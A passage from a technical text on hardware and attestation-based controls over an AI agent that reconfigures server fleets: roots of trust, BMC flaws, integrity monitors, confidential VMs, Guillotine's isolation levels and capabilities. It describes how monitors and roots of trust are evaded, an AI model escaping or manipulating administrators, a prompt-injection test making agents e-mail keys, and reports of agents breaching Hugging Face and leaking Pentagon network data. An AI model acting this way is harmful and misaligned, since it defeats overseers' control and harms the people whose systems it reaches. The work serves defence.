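After the engineer signs, the signing service sends one file to forty servers, and each server should refuse every other file. The program that enforces this is part of the hypervisor or the host's operating system. If someone has already altered that program, it can load an unapproved file and report that it loaded the approved one. The engineer's signature is still valid, but the server no longer has reliable code to check it.

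Moving the check into a lower layer of software helps only until an attacker reaches that layer. A hypervisor can check a kernel, and a System Management Mode handler can check the hypervisor, but no software beneath the handler can check it. All three run on the main processor, so advocates of separate hardware run the check outside it.

An out-of-band attestation device needs its own processor, because host software could otherwise suspend the check. It needs its own memory so a compromised hypervisor cannot edit its code or its list of approved hashes. It also needs its own signing keys, or the host could impersonate it. AMD's security processor had all of these, but Buhren and colleagues could still forge its evidence once they had extracted a key.

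Such a device can stop the server from running any file that lacks an approved signature, but it cannot determine whether the change is needed. Its main use is to enforce a decision that a person has already made.

### From power-on to attestation

The usual hardware witness in a server is a platform root of trust, a small security chip on the main board. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip's main job as verifying the firmware of the server's other components before releasing them from reset. A component in reset has power but executes no instructions, so the chip that controls the reset line determines whether the component starts.

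The root of trust starts first. It runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip's read-only memory, and this code checks the signature on the chip's own updatable firmware. Meanwhile, the main processor and usually the BMC stay in reset.

The root of trust then reads a waiting component's firmware from the flash chip that stores it while the power is off. It hashes the firmware and compares the result with a signed manifest, which lists the firmware images the component may run. The manifest needs a signature because an attacker who could replace the firmware could probably replace an unsigned list too. If everything matches, the root of trust releases the component.

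If something does not match, the component stays in reset. AMI, which sells firmware to server makers, announced a product that extends this rule to attached devices. The product's root of trust exchanges certificates with a Broadcom controller to confirm who made the controller, then compares the controller's signed measurements with known good values. If the comparison fails, the whole system stays in reset.

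The flash chip also needs protection after start-up, because software that controls the host could otherwise write new firmware for the next start. OpenPRoT's *Introduction*, which specifies an open-source firmware stack for platform roots of trust, describes two arrangements. In one, the root of trust sits on the wires between a component and its flash chip. Reads pass through, but the root of trust intercepts each write and repeats it to the flash chip only if its policy allows.

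OpenPRoT prefers the other arrangement for most boards. In it, the root of trust controls a switch that connects the component to one of two flash chips. An update can go onto the spare chip and take effect all at once when the switch moves. But the component has direct access to the chip it is using, so this arrangement relies more on the check at the next start.

The root of trust also responds to attestation requests while the server runs, with signed measurements of its own firmware and, optionally, of other components. After a verifier appraises the measurements, the operator's management system can accept the server, reject it, request more evidence or restrict what it may do. OpenPRoT can also run a verifier on the root of trust itself, which suits sites with no outside connection.

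Chips from different manufacturers need common formats for all this:

- DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, derives a chip's signing keys from a secret unique to that chip and from measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware receives different keys.
- SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, lets one component ask another for its certificate and signed measurements, and DMTF's *SPDM Tech Note*, from the industry body that publishes the standard, describes how BMCs can use it to extend trust from one chip to the rest of the infrastructure.
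- PLDM, the Platform Level Data Model, carries firmware updates and sensor readings between components.

This evidence protects a server only if some decision depends on it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a verifier must be able to grant or withhold privileges, and one that only writes results to an unread log has no effect on security.

False alarms make it expensive to refuse servers that fail attestation. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that a large machine-learning cluster has almost no spare components, so widespread failures would leave the whole cluster idle. An operator who sees many false failures will be tempted to let servers run anyway, including those that failed for a valid reason.

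OpenPRoT is also unfinished. Version 0.5 of the specification is marked as a work in progress, and its sections on how the root of trust and connected devices withstand corruption contain only "TBD". The section on updates is further along. It has each device keep two copies of its firmware, so that a working copy remains if an update fails.

### Caliptra and the inside of the chip

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, which specifies a root of trust built into a larger chip, warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass the checks of a root of trust on a separate chip by attaching a device to the exposed wires that lead to the flash memory. The device could send one image to the root of trust and another to the main processor. This attack is much harder when the root of trust is inside the processor.

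Manufacturers can build Caliptra into processors, graphics chips and storage drives for data centres. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to the CHIPS Alliance slide presentation *Caliptra* (2025). The specification allows two modes, only one of which makes Caliptra a gate for the rest of the chip.

In passive mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware and mostly keeps records about everything else. The chip's ordinary start-up code loads each piece of firmware, checks it, sends its measurement to Caliptra and runs it. Caliptra later signs the measurements. A verifier may learn from them that the wrong firmware started, but Caliptra does not block it. The record's accuracy also depends on the code that supplies the measurements, and CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip among the threats.

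In subsystem mode, Caliptra controls which firmware may run. A component outside the chip, typically a BMC, sends the firmware in a fixed order. Caliptra's own firmware comes first, and Caliptra's read-only code authenticates it. A manifest for the whole chip comes second, and Caliptra authenticates and measures it. The third item is the firmware for a control processor that manages the rest of start-up. Caliptra must authorize that firmware before the control processor may execute it, and the control processor must request Caliptra's authorization for each remaining image.

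In this procedure, the BMC only delivers files. It can send the wrong file or none at all, but it cannot make Caliptra accept a file without the right signature.

Both the vendor and the machine's owner must sign Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image at a cold start and keeps it until the power goes off. Until then, updates need signatures that match both the vendor's key and the owner's. Manufacturers can also record a hash of the owner's key in fuses, which the owner cannot rewrite, and Caliptra then rejects firmware without that owner's signature. With this separation of privilege, an agent that steals a vendor-signed image still cannot install it if the fleet's operator keeps the owner's private key in the signing service.

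Caliptra can store at most eight measurements of other code until its main firmware is running. If the chip produces more, it must disable attestation until the next cold reset, because a verifier might mistake a truncated record for a complete one.

The fleet agent's file is hard for any root of trust to cover because it configures a program that starts long after the firmware, so the operator has to extend the chain of checks upward. The root of trust checks the firmware, the firmware checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the hypervisor, and the hypervisor rejects any configuration file without the signing service's signature. Software still performs the last check, but a chain that starts in hardware verified that software moments earlier. This assurance lasts only until someone exploits the running hypervisor.

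### Management through the BMC

Firmware has settings as well as code. On most servers, one setting turns on the unit that confines a network card to its permitted part of memory. An agent that could turn this unit off would not need to change the hypervisor's file.

*Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (Allen, Jacobsen and Roman, 2020) recommends that only the BMC be able to write a server's firmware and firmware settings, including the BMC's own. Software on the server, even with administrator rights, would have read-only access or none. The paper came from four United States national laboratories, where thousands of people run their own programs on shared supercomputers and some may gain more rights than they should have.

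The same concern led them to a one-way method of provisioning, which means supplying a server with its operating system and configuration. A supercomputer node usually fetches these files over the network when it starts. If they contain a password or key, a user who later takes control of the node can repeat the request and obtain it. Storing the credential in a TPM makes it harder to extract, but most methods still have to get a credential onto the node first.

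Allen and colleagues propose that the BMC deliver the files instead. The BMC receives them over its dedicated network and either presents them to the node as a virtual disk or, where the hardware allows, writes them directly into the node's memory during start-up. Traffic flows only from the BMC to the node, so a user on the node cannot request the files. The BMC can also store a new image in advance, which makes updates faster. In 2020 the laboratories knew of no provisioning tool that implemented all of their ideas.

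This rule would backfire in the current fleet because the agent holds the BMC passwords. If only the BMC can write firmware and settings, those passwords are the only credentials an attacker needs to change either.

The remedy is to move the passwords from the agent to the signing service. The agent would ask the service to restart host 17, and the service would send only that command. The agent could restart a frozen server this way without an engineer, but changing a firmware setting or starting from a different disk image would go through the gate.

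### Flaws in the BMC

Closing the host's own route to the firmware makes the BMC a better target. A BMC is a networked computer with a poor security record. It has a web server, user accounts and a large body of code, and it runs whenever the server has power.

In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC software that many server makers build into their products. An attacker could bypass the login to Redfish, the standard web interface for managing servers, and take control of the BMC. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium confirmed it on machines from HPE, ASUS and ASRock Rack, and warned that an attacker could install malicious firmware, permanently disable the motherboard or keep a server restarting indefinitely.

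An attacker could also exploit the flaw from the server itself, through an internal connection between the host and its BMC. An agent that controlled a host could therefore have reached the BMC without a password or access to the management network. AMI released a fix that month, but each server maker then had to issue its own version, and operators had to install it on every machine. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

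In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw, reported by NVIDIA's researchers, in the check that should keep malicious firmware out of a BMC. In September the security company Binarly reported that it could bypass the fix, and that a second flaw also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust. The firmware image contained a table listing the regions for the checking program to hash. Binarly supplied a false table that pointed to a copy of the genuine content, so the signature still matched while the BMC started from altered code. The attack requires administrator access to the BMC, which the fleet agent has. Supermicro released new firmware for the affected models.

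Designers of roots of trust reply that the BMC should be protected too. A platform root of trust can hold the BMC in reset and check its firmware before releasing it, and Caliptra treats the BMC as an untrusted carrier. With this design, an attacker who broke in through the AMI flaw could not make altered BMC firmware persist after a restart.

This reply is good against altered firmware but weaker against misuse of a genuine BMC, because a BMC with valid firmware still accepts commands from anyone who gets past its login. The Supermicro case also shows that a root of trust can check the wrong thing. MacDonald and colleagues report 64 previously unknown security bugs in the code of three open-source roots of trust.

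BMCs are still useful for carrying approved files to a server, but the decision about which files to accept belongs in a smaller device. The engineer's approval should not depend on any program running on the BMC.

### Monitors for a running system

Roots of trust do most of their checking at start-up. Researchers have also built external integrity monitors, devices that inspect a running system's memory for changes made by an intruder.

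Petroni, Fraser and colleagues described an early hardware witness in *Copilot* (2004). They plugged an expansion card with its own processor and memory into an ordinary Linux computer. The card read the computer's memory directly, without help from the kernel. Every 30 seconds it hashed the kernel's code, the code of loaded modules and the tables that direct system calls, then compared the hashes with known good values. It reported the results over its own connection to an administrator's separate machine.

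*Copilot* detected all twelve real rootkits that the researchers installed, each within 30 seconds, and slowed the host by less than 1 per cent. It required no changes to the kernel, and a compromised kernel could not stop the card from running.

The card could read memory but not the main processor's registers, which hold the addresses the processor uses to find its tables. An attacker could make altered copies of the tables and point the processor at them, while the card kept hashing the untouched originals. In 2007 the researcher Joanna Rutkowska demonstrated a different evasion on AMD machines, in which software rerouted memory requests so that an expansion card read different contents from those the processor used.

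*HyperSentry* (Azab, Ning and colleagues, 2010) addresses the register problem for measuring a running hypervisor. The BMC triggers the measurement through a hardware interrupt that the hypervisor can't block or predict, so a malicious hypervisor has no time to restore the original code. The interrupt puts the main processor into System Management Mode, where a protected handler prepares a measurement program. The program then runs with the hypervisor's own view of memory and registers, and produces a signed result that a remote party can check.

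The researchers tested a prototype with the Xen hypervisor. One measurement took about 35 milliseconds. Measuring every 8 seconds slowed the system by about 2.4 per cent, and every 16 seconds by about 1.3 per cent. The design has a better view but loses some separation, because the measurement runs on the main processor and relies on both the firmware's handler and the BMC. An attacker who controlled the BMC could stop triggering the measurements.

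Both monitors check at intervals, so an intruder can make a change and reverse it between checks. Moon and colleagues built *Vigilare* (2012) to catch such changes by continuously monitoring the traffic between processor and memory. In their tests, it caught every short-lived attack without slowing the host, while a monitor that took periodic snapshots missed some and slowed one memory benchmark by up to 10 per cent. However, *Vigilare* needs a connection to the memory bus inside the chip, so an operator cannot add it to a finished server with an expansion card.

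These devices only detect changes, and someone else has to respond, which limits their use against top-level operations. If the fleet agent loaded a configuration that exposed other customers' memory to a network card, a monitor that checked every 30 seconds might not raise the alarm for half a minute. By then, the card could have sent out about 37 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second. A monitor that checked only for altered code might raise no alarm at all, because only the hypervisor's configuration would have changed.

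### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose building the whole computer around this separation. They worry that an AI model could escape its confinement, by accident or on purpose, and may study the hypervisor to find a way out.

On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and the programs it confines take turns on the same cores (the units that execute instructions). Each leaves traces in the cores' caches and other internal structures, so a program can sometimes infer what the hypervisor has been doing by timing its own operations. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory, and no wires lead from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. The model therefore has no hypervisor traces to detect through timing and no memory address it can use to attack the hypervisor.

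The wires in the other direction let a hypervisor core pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase its hidden internal state or turn it off. The hypervisor core also fixes which parts of the model's memory may contain executable code, so that the model cannot write new programs for itself while it runs.

Hardware prevents a model core from operating any device except through a hypervisor core. To send a network message, the model core writes a request into a small area of shared memory and interrupts the hypervisor core, which examines the request, carries it out if it is acceptable and writes back the result. Hardware also limits the rate of interrupts, so the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with requests. This is the complete mediation that Anderson asked for in 1972.

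The rule also covers the graphics processors that do most of a large model's calculations. Each request to them has to pass through a hypervisor core, and nobody has measured how much that would slow the model.

Administrators supervise the machine from a control console, which reaches the hypervisor cores over dedicated buses that the model cores cannot access. Before it loads a model, the console uses machine attestation to confirm that the hardware and the hypervisor are genuine. The console can then place the model at any of six isolation levels:

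| Level | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Receives any input and sends any output, under the normal monitoring |
| 2. Probation | Works with restricted inputs or outputs, additional logging, or both |
| 3. Severed | Loses all its devices, but its cores stay on so that administrators can examine it |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables reversibly |
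| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but with cables damaged so that people must replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical means destroys the installation |

Seven administrators share control of the console. At least five must agree to move to a less restrictive level, and three are enough to move to a more restrictive one. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys, enforces these thresholds. The hypervisor software can tighten the restrictions by itself but can never loosen them.

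Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators. If it wins over four, they cannot loosen the restrictions, and the remaining three can still tighten them. If it wins over five, they can loosen the restrictions, and the remaining two cannot tighten them. However, three hostile or mistaken administrators can stop the service, and because immolation is the most restrictive level, a literal reading of the rule would let the same three destroy the installation. A real system would probably need a higher threshold for the two levels that cause physical damage.

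The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline, so cutting the console's cable does not free the model. People must inspect the hardware periodically because a model might persuade a technician to bypass a protection or install extra equipment.

For the fleet, Guillotine would solve only part of the problem. It would keep the agent's model away from the hypervisor beneath it, but the agent would reconfigure hypervisors on other machines by sending network messages. At the standard level, such a message is ordinary output, and Guillotine would stop it only if the hypervisor cores had a rule against connections to the management network or the misbehaviour detector recognised the request. Mickens and colleagues treat that detector as a black box, although the whole design depends on its verdicts.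 A fixed rule that lets the agent reach the signing service and blocks its access to every BMC would be far easier to check.

Guillotine is a proposal from an operating systems workshop, with no prototype or measurements, and no working version seems to have appeared since. Some of its parts exist elsewhere. Apple's processors already lock executable memory in a similar way, and researchers have mathematically proved small hypervisors and kernels correct. But the separate cores and private buses would need a new processor.

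The fleet's operator could adopt the rest of this section's hardware sooner, though mostly by buying it with the next generation of servers. The operator cannot add Caliptra to a finished processor, so the agent's older servers would still rely on software for the final refusal.

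## Attested runtimes on the same machine

Many of the fleet's older servers may already support another kind of barrier, the confidential virtual machine. This is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, with memory that the processor encrypts. AMD's server processors have supported confidential virtual machines since 2021, and Intel's newer ones do too. An operator could therefore run the program that checks an agent's requests inside one without buying another device.

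A program in an attested runtime could decide an agent's requests on the same machine, because the processor can in principle provide protected memory and a signing key that ordinary software can't read, as a separate device would. A person reads the policy once, before the program starts applying it, and each decision then takes a fraction of a second. Engineers working in shifts couldn't keep up with an agent that makes thousands of requests a day, and most of those requests don't need a person's judgment.

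The full form of this position also covers top-level operations. If the rules define which hypervisor configurations are safe, the attested program can approve those configurations on its own.

### From launch to signed report

When the host starts a confidential virtual machine with AMD's SEV-SNP technology, it loads the first contents of memory, usually firmware, and AMD's security processor hashes them. A program inside the virtual machine can later request a report containing this hash, called the launch measurement, along with the security processor's firmware version and 64 bytes that the program supplies. The security processor signs the report, and a verifier can trace the signing key back to AMD through a chain of certificates.

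The 64 bytes let a program tie the report to a particular piece of work. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the method for any public program *f*. The program takes an input *x* and a secret *s*, and produces the output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The TEE measured *f* when it loaded, which gave the hash *m*. The program then places

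`d = Hash(x, r)`

in the report. A verifier calculates *m* from the published code, and *d* from the input and output it received. If both match and the signature is valid, *f* produced that output from that input, and the verifier never needs to see *s*.

The method fails if the code is secret, because the TEE signs whatever *d* the program supplies, and the verifier has to check in the code that *f* hashes the real input and output. In the fleet, *x* would be the agent's request, including the file and the list of forty hosts, and *r* would be the decision.

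### Withholding a key until the report matches

To turn a report into a gate, an operator keeps a credential outside the TEE and releases it only to a program with the right report. The exchange has four steps:

1. The gate sends the program a nonce.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE and requests a report that contains the nonce and a hash of the public key.
3. The gate checks the signature, the measurement, the firmware version and the nonce.
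4. If they all match its policy, the gate encrypts the credential with the public key and sends it.

The hash in the second step prevents an attacker from forwarding a genuine report from a healthy machine with a different public key attached, so only the measured program can decrypt the credential. A program with the wrong measurement can still run, but it has no key for privileged operations. Amazon's key management service can make access to keys depend on the measurement of a Nitro Enclave, a type of TEE that the company rents out with its servers.

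*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange in Omega, a platform that runs AI agents inside a confidential virtual machine. Omega's report also includes a hash of separate evidence from the graphics processor that runs the model. The user checks everything before completing the key exchange and sending confidential data.

An Omega user verifies an attestation report once, and later requests travel over the same encrypted connection. This is convenient for sending data but risky for granting top-level authority, because a key released in the morning still works in the afternoon, whatever has happened to the program since. An operator could instead release credentials that expire within minutes. Better still, the key could stay in the fleet's signing service, which would sign one operation for each fresh report. Jin and colleagues measured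 about 98 milliseconds to generate a report and 5 to verify it, so the extra checks would add little delay.

### Privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine

Memory encryption protects a virtual machine from outside attacks, but an agent that took over the kernel inside it could still rewrite the program that checks the agent's requests. AMD therefore added virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3.

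VMPLs work alongside the hardware rings. A kernel can run in ring 0 at VMPL-2 and still be unable to touch memory reserved for VMPL-1. The processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and what each level may do with it, and code at VMPL-0 sets the permissions of the levels below. Omega's design uses three of the four:

| Level | What runs there in Omega |
|---|---|
| VMPL-0 | A small monitor with a virtual TPM |
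| VMPL-1 | The platform's kernel and the orchestrator, which checks agents' requests |
| VMPL-2 | The agents and the language model |

A virtual TPM is a program that does the work of a TPM chip, and its protection depends on where it runs. Cloud providers have usually put virtual TPMs in the hypervisor, where a malicious host could change the registers. If the virtual TPM ran in the same kernel as the workload, an intruder in that kernel could change them too. Running it at VMPL-0 puts it out of reach of both the host and the intruder.

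In Omega, the security processor first measures the monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, the firmware loads the platform's kernel, and the virtual TPM records a measurement of each. Start-up continues only if the measurements match reference values stored in the monitor.

Agents in Omega have no direct access to the network or the disk. To use a tool, an agent calls the orchestrator, which checks the call against a written policy and forwards it only if the policy allows it. Otherwise, the orchestrator returns an error. A policy can list the permitted tools, restrict their arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's permission.

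Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack. In one, hidden instructions told the agent to e-mail the user's secret keys to a stranger. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The researchers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew about, so the results don't show that policies would stop unfamiliar attacks. Against one attack, which changed the amount of a money transfer, the policy worked by asking the user to confirm. The design that comes closest to replacing the human witness therefore still needs one for a sensitive action.

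Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to respond. Omega's agents were on average 7 per cent slower than agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36 per cent slower than agents in containers, which share one kernel and start faster. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, so starting an agent took about a tenth of a second, compared with about 18 seconds when each agent needed its own. Attestation added 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 seconds for the model, though the platform can reuse these measurements.

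However, the prototype did not use VMPLs, and the researchers tested it without measured boot. They timed switches between levels separately and estimated that these would add at most 0.03 per cent. The tests therefore support the policy checker and its speed, but nobody tried to break out of VMPL-2.

### Proof for an outside user

Jin and colleagues were concerned that a dishonest developer might advertise a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's actions or answers, and then switch it off to save money. Their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, gives the user a signed report that the guardrail ran.

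The researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its guardrail into a Nitro Enclave, which Amazon's hypervisor isolates from the rest of a rented server. Amazon's systems measure the code and protect the signing key, so the user has to trust Amazon. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, which reached it over the network. The researchers then altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification caught every change.

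Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25 to 38 per cent slower. The paper gives an average of 34 per cent, but its four published figures average 30. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server the researchers chose for comparison, mainly because everything in an enclave has to fit in memory.

The guardrail can block an answer, but the proof only shows that the guardrail ran, and the user decides how to act on the proof. A gate could refuse any operation that arrives without a proof.

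Jin and colleagues identify a further weakness in their arrangement. The TEE measures the guardrail before the developer's agent joins it in the enclave. If a flaw let the agent run commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail while the reports stayed valid. They suggest admitting only prompts, not executable code. Omega's privilege levels would be a stronger defense, but nobody has built them yet.

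### Evidence about behaviour

Both designs measure code, but an agent with approved code can still follow an attacker's instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed evidence about what an agent does. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers, where an agent runs with all of its user's permissions, often across several projects.

Each agent starts with a profile of the files, network addresses, programs and amounts of data its job requires. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the supercomputer, so an attacker cannot swap in a looser profile. A monitor in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts programs. Every second, the monitor's collector signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.

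The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, AEGIS raises an alert, because two hijacked agents could leak data that way while each looked harmless on its own.

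AEGIS detected four types of attack in all three trials of each, about half a second after the attack began. The delay was half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The agents sent out no more than a few hundred bytes before detection, but only because the test attacks used small payloads.

The verifier used about 0.04 per cent of the processor's time. In a deliberately demanding test, monitoring made file reads 28 per cent slower. Six ordinary workflows, totalling 42 actions, set off no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

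Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not prevent the first step of an attack. It contains a job only after a violation, which may be enough against data theft but is too late for a top-level operation, because the first step could disable the monitor. Despite the paper's title, no TEE backs AEGIS's signatures. It relies on each machine's kernel, and a malicious hypervisor could give that kernel false information.

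### A common record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, argued afterwards that written policies and sandbox settings aren't proof of which controls were in force. OPAQUE had developed TRACE, a standard way to provide that proof, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the specification.

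A TRACE record is a signed file about one run of an agent. According to the preview specification, *TRACE v0.1*, it includes the model's name, the type of TEE and its measurement, a hash of the policy, and a label for how confidential the data was. It also includes the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript. Anyone can verify the record without contacting its issuer.

TRACE is only a format, so it cannot stop an agent from doing anything. Its records are also too brief to show which hosts the fleet agent changed. An investigator would need the transcript for that, and could use the record to check that nobody had edited the transcript. One field in the record gives the policy's enforcement mode, which is "enforce" in the published sample. A relying party should check this field, because the policy's hash is the same whether the runtime enforced the policy or only consulted it.

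A companion program called cMCP handles enforcement. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* presents it as a developer preview. cMCP sits between an agent and the tools it calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, explains that cMCP checks each call inside a TEE and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The TEE's report includes a hash of the policy, so a verifier can tell whether someone replaced the approved policy.

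In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov outlines a related way to bind an agent's signed action records to hardware evidence so that a verifier can appraise both together.

| Design | When it acts | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | Before a forbidden call | 7% slower than virtual machines, 36% slower than containers |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail may block an answer, but the proof only records | 25–38% slower, at 18.5 times the hourly price |
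| AEGIS | After the first violation | About 0.04% of processor time for the verifier, up to 28% on file reads |
| TRACE | Never (cMCP enforces separately) | None of its own, as a format |

### Faulty code with a valid report

An attestation report identifies the code that ran but does not show how well that code works. When Jin and colleagues tested their own system, one of its guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content. Every answer it missed would have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also test answers against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

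Attestation doesn't detect bugs in an approved policy. Bodea and colleagues publish a rule meant to limit an agent to one purchase, but the printed version permits calls to `buy_item` and counts calls to `but_item`. If an operator copied the misprint, the count would stay at zero and the agent could make unlimited purchases. Attestation would still succeed, because the policy's hash would match the approved one. The researchers presumably tested a correct version, since their policy blocked every repeated purchase.

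An operator can correct such a mistake in the policy for an ordinary tool, but at the highest privilege level the correction may come too late.

Like measured boot, a typical TEE report covers only the state at launch (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, *ExclaveFL*, 2026). MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes launch-time attestation as well established but continuous attestation as still largely undefined.

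### Attacks on the shared processor

The checker in a TEE runs on the same processor as the software it should be protected from, and its data passes through the same memory modules. In 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to the server could exploit this cheaply. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket to watch or redirect the traffic.

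An interposer for the older DDR4 memory cost about $50. The Agentic AI Foundation estimates that one for DDR5, the current type, costs under $1,000. The attacks worked despite encryption because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Researchers used this method to recover Intel attestation keys, which are enough to forge reports.

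Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to resist someone who can tamper with the memory hardware, and that operators should secure the building. That is a fair answer for the fleet's operator, who owns the servers and mainly worries about a software agent, but not for a customer who rented a confidential virtual machine to avoid trusting the provider. Even the fleet's operator has to guard against keys extracted from other machines, as in the attack by Buhren and colleagues, so the gate should accept reports only from processors on a list of the operator's own.

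Other attacks need no physical access. Some use side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or the pattern of changes in encrypted memory. AMD's responses include a feature in newer processors that hides encrypted memory from the host and advice on writing programs that leave fewer traces. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host interfere with code running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD supplied updates, but in the fleet the agent installs them, so the gate should check the firmware version in each report rather than assume the update was installed.

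The agent platforms don't guarantee protection against these attacks. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks from Omega's threat model. They also prove mathematically that Omega's attestation protocol is secure, but the proof assumes that the processor's own attestation works.

Guo and colleagues assume that the leaks will happen and try to make them harmless. They designed ExclaveFL for federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. Its "exclaves" protect a program from alteration without relying on secrecy. Only the hardware holds the signing key, and it signs a record for each step, with hashes of the input, the code and the output. An attacker who read all of the program's memory would find no key to forge evidence with. A full version needs changes to the processor's firmware, so the researchers tested a slightly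 weaker one on SEV-SNP with a virtual TPM. It slowed training by less than 12 per cent.

The same principle suggests keeping the fleet's top-level credentials out of the TEE. A leak of the attested checker's memory would expose any credentials it holds. If the checker only sends the signing service a signed decision to act on, an attacker would have to forge that decision.

### The fleet with an attested checker

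Suppose the operator puts such a checker in a confidential virtual machine on one of the fleet's servers. An engineer approves a rule that a configuration file may let virtual machines use a network card directly only if it also confines the card to their memory. The agent submits its configuration file, and the checker issues a decision with a report that covers the file, the hosts and the rule. The signing service verifies the report and signs the file. The exchange could take under a second, with no engineer involved.

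The checker would also be safer than the agent's present runtime if the rule were wrong. SEV-SNP blocks both the hypervisor and devices from a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so an unconfined network card could not rewrite the checker. Customers in ordinary virtual machines would not have this protection. The host could still suspend the checker, but the signing service would then receive no decision and sign nothing.

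The attestation report would not cover the hypervisor. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as a possible attacker and measures only what is inside the confidential virtual machine. The checker can therefore prove that it approved a file, but not that forty hosts loaded that file and no other. That evidence has to come from the hosts' own measured boot or from a root of trust on the main board.

Some requests will also fit no rule, such as one for a type of card that didn't exist when the engineer wrote the policy. The checker has to refuse these or send them to a person over an out-of-band channel. Changes to the policy need the same treatment. So do changes to the signing service's list of accepted measurements, which is as sensitive as its list of engineers.

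## Removing top-level authority instead of witnessing it

The fleet's signing service now holds the key for hypervisor configurations, the passwords to every BMC, the list of engineers and the list of accepted measurements. Each addition took something dangerous away from the agent but made the service a better target. Some designers therefore consider guarding a powerful account second best to eliminating it or, failing that, keeping it out of every agent's reach.

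The argument for removing top-level authority is that an agent may only need to load one file on forty hosts, but an account that can do this can usually do everything else as well. The approval step then has to prevent misuse every time, including when a password is stolen, an action is mislabelled or a tired engineer signs a request at night. Removing the account eliminates the risk that its password will be stolen.

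An agent with an administrator's credentials can do harm without attacking a gate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a WIRED report from October 2026 about a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent, with administrative credentials, to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

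Hegelich and colleagues relate such failures to the "confused deputy" that Norman Hardy described in 1988, a program that has authority from two sources and can't keep them apart. The fleet agent gets its credentials from the operator and some of its instructions from support tickets. When it acts on a ticket, it uses the operator's full rights, no matter who wrote it.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable permission to perform one action on one object, such as restarting host 17. Its holder can pass on a narrower version but not a wider one.

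Access-control lists are more familiar than capabilities. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains the difference with a table that has resources down the side and agents along the top. An access-control list is one row, which the service checks to see who may use that resource. An agent holds the capabilities in its column and presents the right one with each request. In that proposal, a capability is a signed file containing the identities of the agent and the grantor, the target and the limits on use. The service can check all this without looking the agent up in a central directory.

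When each request carries the authority to make it, a deputy is less likely to be tricked into misusing its authority. An agent working on a ticket with only a capability for host 17 cannot act on host 18, even if the ticket asks it to.

The rule for passing a capability on is set inclusion. If a capability's scope is the set of operations it permits, then

`Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)`

so every operation in the child's scope must also be in the parent's. In the fleet, three agents might form this chain:

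| Agent | Permitted action | Hosts | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
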